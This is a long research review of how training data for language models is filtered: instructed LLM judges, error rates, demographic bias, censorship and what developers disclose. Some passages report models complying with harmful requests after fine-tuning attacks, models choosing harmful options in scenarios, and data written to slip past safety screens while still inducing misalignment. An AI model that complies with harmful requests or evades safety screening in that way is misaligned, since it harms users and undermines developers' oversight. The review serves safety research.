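Their instruction asks a model to rate how unsafe a text is from 0 to 5. Unlike FineWeb-Edu's rubric, it doesn't add up points, and the most serious problem sets the score. GPT-4o-mini rated a sample to provide reference scores. For the full collection, the researchers used the same instruction with Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, together with a small embedding classifier, and kept whichever score was higher. Using the higher score means that one alarmed judge is enough, which reduces misses at the cost of more false alarms:

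| Filter | Share found of pages that GPT-4o-mini scored 1 or higher | Share found of pages scored 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard, a ready-made safety classifier from Meta | 10% | 26% |
| Embedding classifier | 77% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B with the instruction | 89% | 52% |
| Higher score of the last two | 95% | 75% |

Qwen flagged most of the unsafe pages but underrated the severity of many of the serious ones. Other small models overrated harmless pages. A Llama model gave an article about motorized sunglasses a 4, citing self-harm and radiation, apparently because the article opened with a joke about the Sun. A smaller Qwen model gave a page of Christmas worksheets for preschoolers a 3 for illegal activity.

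Maini and colleagues then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data. They rewrote unsafe text instead of discarding all of it. A Llama model turned pages with scores of 1 to 3 into lessons, podcasts or conversations that explain why the subject is sensitive. Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and some of these dialogues became short articles on ethics.

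All the models received the same safety training afterwards. The researchers next fine-tuned them on ordinary mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests:

| Training text | Complied with harmful requests | Average on nine standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
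| Pages scored 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | – |
| The same, plus articles on ethics | 20.0% | 42.9% |

The model trained only on the safest text was more likely to comply with harmful requests than the model trained on unfiltered text. Maini and colleagues think it didn't learn how to respond to harmful material because its training text contained none. Compliance fell to about 8 percent when they marked unsafe passages with a warning tag during training and steered the model away from text likely to carry the tag.

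The experiment measured willingness to help rather than ability to help, so its results don't contradict the case for filtering out hazardous knowledge. The rewriting instructions require the model to keep as much of the original information as possible. A rewritten page may therefore contain the same facts in a more responsible tone, which wouldn't help a developer who wants a model not to know them.

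O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise scientific facts because they come from a small number of documents. They suggest it fails for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance because these need no particular facts and can arise from all sorts of text. They also tested the models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered variants did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones.

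*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives another reason why removing knowledge from training data needn't make a model worse at refusing. The researchers trained models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. Models trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the other questions. They may only have needed to tell familiar material from unfamiliar, which is easier than telling an insult from a quotation of one. Models trained on data filtered by document did badly in the same test, refusing harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

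#### Text about misbehaving AI

Some researchers worry that a model trained on stories and papers about AI systems that deceive people will learn to act like those systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by removing such text, again with keyword lists rather than a language model. One list covered discussion of AI in general, and the other intelligent non-human characters described in negative terms. Together they flagged about 9 percent of the main training data.

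The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters and asked them what an AI assistant would do in thousands of invented situations, each with an acceptable option and a harmful but tempting one. They tested one set of questions drawn from articles and another drawn from textbooks:

| Training data | Harmful choices, article questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
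| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding documents written by language models helped far more, even though they made up only about 1 percent of the training data. The documents described situations like those in the article questions, so some of the improvement on those questions may reflect direct preparation for the test. But none were written for the textbook questions, and the improvement there was almost as large. Combining filtering with the added documents worked about as well as adding the documents alone.

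With only two options, random choices would be harmful half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45 percent shows at most a slight preference for acceptable behavior. The added documents still helped after Tice and colleagues trained the models further to make them chatbots and instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with the added documents then made harmful choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered one. However, choosing an option in a written scenario is very different from acting on it with real tools.

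### The dispute over narrow and broad filters

In early 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained why the company had decided that filtering was not the right protection against chemical and biological weapons. Wei granted that filtering is attractive because, if a model doesn't have the knowledge, it matters much less whether someone tricks it into answering or steals its weights.

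According to Wei, it is hard to decide how much to remove. Anthropic found that removing only information directly about such weapons had a relatively small effect on what models could do. Removing more had mixed results, which further research might have improved. But Wei expected that the filter would have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry to make a model truly unhelpful to an attacker. That would make the model much less useful to scientists, and Wei was not convinced the reduction in risk would be worth it.

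Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with search and other tools. Anthropic had also tried filtering training data related to this ability, but that did not provide enough assurance. The company preferred classifiers that screen conversations, partly because it can update them when someone finds a way around them.

Kyle O'Brien, *Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, replied in a personal capacity that Wei's account was useful but left out too much to settle the matter. O'Brien asked how sophisticated the filters were and how much harmless science the models lost for each reduction in dangerous ability. O'Brien also asked whether the tests used textbook questions or realistic tasks designed by experts, and whether Anthropic had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

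O'Brien also asked what had replaced the removed documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, replacing the flagged documents with general biology text had prevented most of the damage to harmless biology knowledge. A team that deleted the documents, or replaced them with random web pages, could have overestimated how much filtering has to damage a model's knowledge of science.

The published numbers are compatible with both positions. Chen and colleagues' 2.9-point drop with no measurable side effects fits Wei's description of narrow filtering as harmless but weak. O'Brien and colleagues' models scored close to chance on WMDP while largely keeping their college-level biology, which suggests that a filter can separate hazardous knowledge from general biology. But those models were small, and it is much easier to lower scores on a multiple-choice test of facts than to weaken a leading model's ability to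 plan, search and solve problems over many steps. No one can tell whether the disagreement comes from the filters, the models or the tests unless Anthropic publishes its later experiments.

O'Brien and colleagues' experiment supports Wei on search tools, because their filtered models used hazardous information as soon as it was in the prompt. They point out that an attacker who can find the right document for the model could also read it without the model's help. This is less reassuring when the model does the searching and can explain what it finds. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* makes a better case for keeping the filter by arguing that a model without the knowledge has to look it up or work it out step by step, which gives a monitoring program more chances to notice.

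Developers can monitor a model only while they control access to it. Someone running a downloaded copy can switch off any classifier, so monitoring, which Wei prefers to filtering, isn't an option for open-weight models. O'Brien considers filtering most important for these models, despite its limits.

For models that stay on a developer's servers, O'Brien proposed training two versions. The main version would be trained on filtered data and would be enough for more than 99 percent of users. The developer would then train a copy further on the removed text and offer it to registered biologists and others with a legitimate need. The token-level study suggests that this would take little training, since a filtered model regains most of the missing ability early on. Attackers exploit this quick recovery, but here it would help the developer, who already has the removed text. The proposal doesn't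 deal with search tools, and it requires the developer to decide who counts as a legitimate user. But it would let a developer filter broadly without taking the science away from everyone, which was Wei's main objection.

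## How often are the verdicts wrong?

A filter's measured error rate depends on who supplies the correct answers and on how common the unwanted text is. The same filter can be correct on 99 percent of the documents it flags in a test but on under 1 percent of those it flags in a web crawl, where unwanted text is much rarer.

### Where the correct answers come from

Researchers check the filter's verdicts against labels from people or a stronger language model, or they test the filter on documents that a model wrote to fit labels chosen in advance.

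The most direct way to check a filter's verdicts is to compare them with people's labels, but people disagree. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack et al. (2025) had 15 colleagues apply FineWeb-Edu's rubric to 511 web pages, with three people grading each page from 0 to 5. In a pilot without training, some misunderstood the task despite having the written instructions. After a training session, at least two of the three graders gave the same grade on 78.5 percent of the pages. On 14 percent, the highest and lowest grades were at least 3 points apart. With a cutoff of 3, one grader would have kept each of those pages and another would have discarded it, so any filter would disagree with one of them.

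The choice of pages also affects the result. The two experts who labeled pages for Mendu and colleagues agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but GPT-4o had preselected most of the candidate pages. If it missed some kind of harmful page at that stage, the test contains few or no pages of that kind, and GPT-4o's measured recall is too high.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that a Llama model gave web pages higher grades than students did, but the way they selected the pages may also explain part of the gap. They chose roughly equal numbers of pages at each of Llama's grades. Since most web pages deserve a low grade, the pages that Llama graded 4 or 5 include many that it overrated by chance. Even a model with no general bias would give such a sample higher grades than people would, on average. Ali and colleagues found that a later Llama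 model's grades matched people's well.

Labels from a stronger model cost little, so the test can be much larger. But any mistake the two models share counts as a correct answer. HarmFormer, which Mendu and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's labels, makes mistakes on the same news reports as GPT-4o. A perfect copy of GPT-4o would have an F1 score of 1.0 against GPT-4o's labels but only 0.83 against the experts'.

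A small number of human labels can show that a model is too inaccurate to use as the reference for testing other models. Maini and colleagues found that Llama models often rated a page 4 or 5 for harm when both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers rated it 0. If they had treated Llama's ratings as correct, the more accurate models would have appeared to miss a lot of harmful text.

Researchers who use machine-written documents avoid disputes over labels and can generate as many harmful examples as they want. But these documents can be much easier to classify than real pages, which would explain why the prompted filter that Chen and colleagues tested did best on them and performed disappointingly on real training data.

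### When one document in 10,000 is harmful

Suppose a collection has a billion documents and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. A filter flags 95 percent of the harmful documents (its recall) and 1 percent of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

| | Documents | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 999,900,000 | 9,999,000 | 989,901,000 |

The filter removes about 10.1 million documents, and only 0.94 percent of them are harmful. In general, if π is the harmful share of the collection, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

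precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Researchers often test filters on sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents, which makes π one half. The table shows the same filter on collections with different harmful shares:

| Harmful share | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test) | 99% | 0.97 |
| 4% | 80% | 0.87 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.16 |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.02 |

The 4 percent row is realistic for broad categories of harm. GPT-4o, using the instruction from Mendu and colleagues, labeled 4.1 percent of Common Crawl pages and 2.1 percent of C4 pages as toxic. Those shares include its false positives. Detailed weapons knowledge is presumably much rarer.

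Few test sets are large enough to measure the error rates that matter here. For half of the removed documents in the example to be harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. As a rule of thumb, if a filter removes none of n harmless test documents, its false-positive rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence. After a test on 500 harmless documents with no false positives, the rate could therefore still be as high as 0.6 percent, and confirming a rate of 1 in 10,500 would take more than 31,000 documents. Missed documents are even harder to find, because only about 1 in 198,000 of the kept documents is harmful.

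A second filter helps if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, running it on the flagged documents would cut the harmless removals to about 100,000 and raise precision to 47 percent, but missed documents would rise from 5,000 to 9,750. In practice, if one filter wrongly flags a news report, the next is likely to do the same, so the improvement would be smaller.

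#### When the waste is tolerable

The 10 million harmless documents are 1 percent of the collection. If they are an ordinary mix of pages, a developer with plenty of text can do without them. Quality filters discard far more, and O'Brien and colleagues removed over 8 percent of their documents with little effect on the model's general knowledge. The 5,000 missed documents may matter more, since a model can learn a good deal from a small amount of text.

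False positives are seldom spread evenly across subjects. A filter for dangerous biology mostly makes its mistakes on harmless biology. If the collection had 20 million biology documents and the filter wrongly flagged 8 million of them, the model would lose 40 percent of the biology documents. False positives also add work if people have to check each flagged document. At one minute each, 10.1 million documents would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work.

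### Agreement between people and models

When a label is rare, two filters can agree on most documents by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two filters each flag 2 percent of documents at random, both kinds of agreement are 96 percent, so kappa is 0.

In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models labeled answers about treatment using identical prompts. For one label, the models agreed on a large share of the answers, but chance agreement was high because nearly all the answers lacked the label, and the models did not agree on which answers had it. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.118 across the study's comparisons.

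Models can do much better on web pages. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a collection of 24 trillion tokens, six people each labeled 575 documents by subject, type, depth of reasoning and educational level. Each person agreed more with two strong language models than with the other five people.

The models may have been more accurate than the people. Suppose each person answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent. Two people then agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent, of documents, while a perfect model agrees with each of them on 80 percent. But a model that always gave the most popular answer would also agree with most people, even when that answer was wrong.

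*NormasTCU* (2026) found the opposite when people and models judged whether documents in Brazilian Portuguese were relevant to a search. It used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses:

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Between people | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Between models | 0.63 to 0.91 |
| Between a person and a model | Mostly 0.41 to 0.60, sometimes 0.21 to 0.40 |

The models tended to give higher relevance ratings than people did, and those with less of this bias matched people's ratings more closely. Models that share a bias tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among several models is weak evidence that their verdicts are right.

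### Changing the instruction

Developers compare wordings when they choose an instruction, but apparently nobody has published how many documents in a web collection would get a different verdict if the wording changed. The evidence on the effect of wording comes from models that judge other kinds of text.

Deleting an instruction that a model cannot follow can still change its verdicts. *SWARM* (2026), a study of Russian propaganda in search results, told the model to repeat its assessment nine times and choose the most frequent answer, but limited its output to eight tokens, which made this impossible. Deleting the sentence with that instruction raised a 7-billion-parameter model's F1 score from 0.624 to 0.633 and made a larger model slightly worse. The researchers had turned off random sampling, so the changes came from the deletion.

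Removing a more important part has a larger effect, which also depends on the model. *The Brittle Compass* (2026) tested shortened instructions for classifying Slovak media coverage of migration. These are the F1 scores, averaged over the categories, for two models from the same Llama 4 family:

| Instruction | Maverick | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Without the task description | 0.75 | 0.85 |
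| Without the examples | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Without either | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Maverick relied more on the examples, and Scout relied more on the description. A developer who tested only on Scout might shorten the instruction by dropping the examples, which would make Maverick noticeably worse.

Rewording the prompt can also change the grades a model gives without changing the order of the documents much. In *NormasTCU*, the same model gave different proportions of each grade under different prompts, although its judgments remained highly consistent. In a training-data filter, this would change how much text passes a fixed threshold.

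Developers who use a language model's paraphrases to test how much the wording of an instruction affects verdicts may underestimate the effect. *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* (2025) collected 12 instructions written by people and 12 written by models for the same task, and the wording varied more among those written by people.

### Changing the model

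The choice of model affects how well a training-data filter works. Ali and colleagues had 12 open models apply FineWeb-Edu's rubric to their 511 pages. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, was much worse than the others at ranking the pages, and a substantial share of its answers contained no valid grade.

Google's Gemma 3 27B came closest to the human graders' ranking of the pages, but it was among the worst at matching their grades because it tended to grade one point too high. When the researchers applied a threshold of 3 to a larger collection, Gemma kept more text than Llama 3.3 70B, which kept more than a Mistral model. The three models still ranked documents similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. The researchers therefore recommend keeping a fixed share of documents from the top of each model's ranking, instead of using the same threshold for every model.

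A fixed share is less suitable for harm, where the developer wants to remove every document that meets a definition. The models that Mendu and colleagues tested with their instruction, which they had tuned for GPT-4o, differed mainly in how much they missed:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 79% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 76% | 55% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% | 23% |
| A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 | 50% | 3% |

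A less suitable model may flag too much instead of missing more, as happened with the Llama models that Maini and colleagues tried. A developer therefore can't tell in advance which way a new model will err.

### Language and document length

To test other languages, Ali and colleagues translated their pages into 35 European languages and kept the instruction in English. All but one of the models they considered usable did about equally well across languages. The small classifiers they trained on the models' grades were noticeably worse in Irish, Maltese and Basque.

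Translation makes this test easier than real filtering. A page translated from English still has the subject and structure of an English page, and the translation software may have produced cleaner text than a typical Maltese website contains. The test also covered only educational value, and Mendu and colleagues tested their harm filter only in English.

There is less evidence on document length, and no study seems to vary it while holding everything else constant. With the instruction from Mendu and colleagues, GPT-4o's precision was 72 percent on OpenAI's set of short texts, lower than on web pages, but its recall was higher, at 91 percent. The two sets also differ in subject and labeling, so length may not be the cause.

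Some filters cut a long document into chunks and give the whole document the highest harm score of any chunk. This catches a harmful paragraph deep in a document, but every extra chunk is another chance for a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 9.6 percent of harmless ten-chunk documents (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Long documents such as books and reports would be wrongly flagged most often.

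A classifier can make more errors when it reads only the beginning of a document. Mendu and colleagues raised their classifier's F1 score from 0.83 to 0.85 by letting it read 1,024 tokens instead of 512.

### Traits that leave no sign in the text

A sufficiently careful reader could avoid all these errors. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is a different kind of failure, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output contains no sign of it.

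In the basic experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, then train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. After training, the student names cats as its favorite animal more often than before. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats this as one case of a wider effect, in which a student acquires a bias from data where a human reader or a language model judge finds little or no trace of it.

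Cloud and colleagues offered a partial explanation. If teacher and student start from the same parameters, training the student to imitate the teacher's output moves the student's parameters in a similar direction to the teacher's, whatever the output is about. They found no transfer between models that started from different random parameters.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find such transfer, but it was much weaker. They counted how often a student favored the teacher's animal more than every comparison student that had trained on an unbiased model's numbers:

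| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same design, different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The increase is in the probability, in percentage points, that the student names the animal.

They also tested how the lists pass on the teacher's preference. They counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's answers, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These lists produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in three small Pythia models and 5 to 36 percent in four OLMo models. At least in Pythia, then, much of the signal was in how often each number occurred across thousands of lists, which no filter can detect by judging one document at a time.

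There is some dispute over how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained every parameter. It also depended on the standard text that precedes each conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers with the same opening text as in training and in 13 percent without it, compared with 9 percent before training.

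Tang and colleagues later saw the effect when they trained every parameter of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't always necessary. Nief and colleagues may still be right that the effect is fragile in the larger chat models they used.

None of these experiments trained a model from scratch on a web crawl. The students trained on thousands of examples from a single biased teacher, but a crawl mixes text from many people and models, which would probably weaken any one model's influence. The risk is greater when a developer uses one model to write or rewrite much of the training data. In that case, the developer knows which model produced the text and can test that model for unwanted traits, which is more useful than rereading its output.

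Deliberate attempts to get past a filter are a separate problem. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that data written to pass a safety screen can still make a model misaligned.

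## Whose writing and which subjects get removed?

A filter makes more mistakes on some writers and subjects than on others. Researchers have repeatedly found this problem in word lists and classifiers, and language models that judge text have a similar one. Most of these studies count what a filter removes but don't train a model on what is left, so they don't show how much worse the resulting model would serve the people affected.

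### School newspapers

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) applied a rebuilt version of GPT-3's quality filter to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers and matched the schools to census data. Larger schools and those in richer, more urban and better educated areas tended to score higher.

Each effect was small, but they add up. A school's average score was 1 percentage point higher where the median home value was twice as high, or where the share of adults with college degrees was 17 points higher. By the study's formula, a school in a wholly urban county would score about 12 points higher than one in a wholly rural county if homes near it also cost four times as much and the share of graduates was 50 points higher. All the factors in the formula together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

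The subject of an article mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The scores also had little to do with other ideas of quality. Unreliable news sites scored about as well as reliable ones, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

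### Seven filters and four groups of people

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, studied the people a text mentions instead of the people who wrote it. They took five samples of about 100,000 English web pages each from Common Crawl and searched them for people listed in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions. They sorted the people by gender and by origin, with "post-colonial" including minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. They then measured the share of mentions that each of seven filters removed:

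| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia examples | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
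| Quality classifier, WebText-style examples | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The first five filters look for harmful text, and each removed women at least as often as men of the same origin. The subject matter of the pages explains part of this gap. C4's list mostly matched sexual words, and pornographic actor was the occupation that the harm filters removed most often among Western women. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad, but it still leaves women with a smaller share of the mentions. Other removals are harder to defend, since the five most common matches for the Hatebase list included the phrases "married to" and "of white".

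The two quality classifiers removed a larger share of the text associated with men, and far more text overall. They were also poor at removing harmful text. The Wikipedia version removed 15 percent of all sentences but less than 10 percent of those that another filter had flagged as harmful.

None of the seven filters was a language model following written instructions. The experiment also covers only people listed in Wikidata, which has more entries for men and Westerners.

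### Language models as safety judges

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compares the two word lists, Dolma's classifier and a neural hate-speech classifier with three safety judges, which are language models with 8 billion parameters each: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and an academic model named MD-Judge. Developers normally use such judges to screen chatbot conversations. The judges resemble instructed filters because they apply a written list of harms, but their developers have also fine-tuned them for the task.

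To compare groups, the researchers used 72,659 Common Crawl sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. These are the shares that each system flagged, depending on whom the sentence mentioned:

| Sentence mentions | C4's word list | Dolma's classifier | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47.3% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
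| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

Although the judges read sentences in context, they were about as uneven as C4's word list and more uneven than Dolma's word-counting classifier. Llama Guard flagged sentences about women 1.55 times as often as sentences about men. The ratio was 1.30 for the word list and 1.09 for Dolma's classifier.

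But these gaps are hard to interpret because of how the researchers chose the sentences. Nearly all the sentences about Central America contained a word from C4's list. If most of them came from pornographic pages, a perfect judge would flag most of them too. The table therefore can't show how often a judge would flag an ordinary sentence about a Guatemalan or a transgender person.

The judges were better at finding kinds of harm that the filters were not designed to catch, such as private information. They also avoided some of the filters' mistakes. For example, Dolma's classifier flagged a description of how to examine a wart, but Llama Guard and MD-Judge rated it safe.

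Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of what the judges flagged. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so these percentages aren't error rates for the web. The students' reasons also conflicted. They chose to remove some advertisements for sexual services because the text objectified sex workers, and to keep others because sex workers might otherwise go unrepresented. Anyone writing an instruction for the model would have to decide which reason takes priority.

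### Dialect

A filter can also remove writing in some dialects more often than in others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that C4's word list removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6 percent in White-aligned English. A program trained on tweets identified the dialects.

FineWeb-Edu's distilled classifier may have a similar effect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found African American Language in about 0.03 percent of FineWeb's documents and 0.0009 percent of FineWeb-Edu's, roughly one-thirtieth the share. Some of this drop is probably legitimate. Native speakers who checked a sample from C4 found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts the detection program had flagged. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names, which an educational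 filter ought to remove.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) comes closer to testing instructed filters. Törnberg wrote 35 short texts in both Standard American English and African American English, with the same content, and asked 19 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about them. On average, the models labeled the tone of the African American English versions professional 77 percentage points less often, and their writers educated 69 points less often. Both gaps appeared in all 19 models. Eighteen also rated the African American English versions as more toxic, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 points.

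A filter told to favor "professional" or "well-written" text could therefore remove much of the writing in a dialect, even if its instructions never mention dialect. Asking the model to explain its decisions may not reveal the problem, because such explanations rarely mention these biases. Törnberg did not test whether telling the models to ignore dialect would reduce the bias.

### Subjects

Quality filters also change the mix of subjects. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites whose creators had described themselves. When they used a GPT-3-style classifier to remove the lowest-scoring 10 percent of pages, it removed 33 percent of home inspectors' pages. When they kept only the top 10 percent, 38 percent of news correspondents' pages remained.

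Some biases the researchers expected did not appear. Nearly all the filters kept individuals' pages more often than organizations' pages, and a country's wealth had no significant relationship with the scores of its pages. However, one program for detecting English was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe, partly because some pages mixed English with another language.

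Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured how much of a quality filter's benefit comes from the subjects and formats it selects. They wrote definitions of 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing, and labeled web pages with distilled classifiers. The mix that works best for MMLU is heavy on science, history and health, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier favors a similar one. Reproducing only the filter's mix of topics and formats, without its scores for individual pages, gave up to 84 percent of its improvement on benchmarks.

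Some developers remove subjects deliberately. To keep out Russian state propaganda, *TildeOpen LLM* sorted Russian-language text into 200 clusters by vocabulary and removed every cluster with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT. This method can't separate propaganda about a war from a rebuttal or a survivor's account, which a filter that follows written instructions could try to do.

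### Removing viewpoints

A filter that can distinguish between opinions on the same subject would also help a censor. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the techniques for making AI systems safe are equally suited to controlling information. Keyword lists can remove a particular event from the training data, while language-model filters can remove more abstract ideas and viewpoints. A user can see when a chatbot refuses to answer, but may not notice that its training data lacked one side of an argument.

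Ball and Hackemann cite reports that Chinese AI companies remove politically "problematic" text before training. Researchers have also found that Western models avoid sensitive subjects when users write in Simplified Chinese, apparently because much of the available text in that script has already passed through government censorship.

Ball and Hackemann consider pretraining filters the hardest to misuse among the methods they examine. A censor needs access to the training process and enough computing power to train a model from scratch, whereas changing a chatbot's hidden instructions costs almost nothing. But a developer who is about to train a model anyway pays only for the filter. Zhang and Nowak's filter for political passages cost $570 in total. Changing its target from politics in general to one side of a dispute might take only a new sentence in the instruction and another set of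 labels.

One objection is that governments don't need such filters, since they can ban models they dislike. Another is that courts and laws protect free expression in democracies. Ball and Hackemann reply that legal protection depends on a state able and willing to enforce it, so it doesn't help when the state is the censor. They don't want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards can also do serious harm.

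Written standards can also make filtering decisions easier to challenge, but this depends heavily on outsiders being able to read them. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* argues that every selection of text involves a judgment about whose language is valuable. GPT-3's filter put rural students at a disadvantage without anyone deciding that it should, and critics had no written criterion to challenge. An instruction to remove criticism of a government would at least be evidence of censorship if it became public. If it stayed secret, a censor could filter just as precisely with little risk of being held to account.

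### Possible remedies

Publishing the instruction would let people object to particular criteria. Outsiders would also need to know which model the developer used, because models differ in how they apply the same wording. They would need a sample of its verdicts or the distilled classifier itself, too. But spammers and propagandists could use the published instruction to write text that fits the criteria. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that malicious actors could already exploit classifiers' preference for a Wikipedia-like style.

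Developers can also measure errors separately for each group. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 1 percent of documents in standard English and 20 percent of those in a dialect that makes up 0.1 percent of the collection. Its overall error rate is 1.02 percent, which doesn't reveal the problem. A developer could find the disparity by running the same passages through the filter in both dialects, as Törnberg did with the 19 models. Dolma's developers tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects, but Stranisci and Hardmeier describe this as an exception.

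*FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) adds labels for regions and cultures to FineWeb. A developer could use these labels to compare the collection before and after filtering. The amount of text about a given cultural topic already differs between regions by a factor of more than 100.

If a filter favors some subjects too strongly, a developer can set each subject's share first and then select the best pages within each subject. Wettig and colleagues did this with their topics and formats, which raised the average benchmark score of a model trained on pages selected by FineWeb-Edu's classifier from 54.2 to 56.2 percent. They chose the shares to improve benchmark scores, but a developer could also choose them to protect underrepresented subjects.

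Rewriting a document instead of deleting it can preserve its information, as Maini and colleagues tried to do with unsafe pages, but it may lose the writer's voice. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes models replacing the dialect with standard English, so a rewritten collection could lose the dialect even if it keeps the subjects its speakers wrote about.

Even if a filter keeps more text in a dialect, that text may represent the dialect's speakers poorly. Deas and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 might be inappropriate for a model to imitate and might reinforce stereotypes. The native speakers who rated the texts often disagreed about which ones had these problems.

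## What have developers disclosed about the filters behind frontier models?

The developers of the leading closed models, including recent Claude and GPT models, confirm that they filter their training data but don't give enough detail for anyone to reproduce or check the filters. Some developers of open models disclose far more, and their reports show that large models have been trained on text chosen with the help of an instructed filter.

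### Reports that describe the filter

To reconstruct a filter of this kind, a reader needs to know which model judged the text, what instruction it was given, what the threshold was, how much text passed and how often its judgments were wrong. Open data projects come closest to disclosing all of this. Penedo and colleagues published all five facts for FineWeb-Edu, and Liang released the code and models behind Atlantic-CC.

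Meta gave an early and fairly clear account of its filtering in its 2024 report on Llama 3. Its researchers described their quality requirements to Llama 2, had it judge whether web pages met them, and trained a small classifier on its answers. An instructed filter therefore helped choose Llama 3's training data. But Meta did not publish the instruction or the threshold, so nobody can repeat the process exactly.

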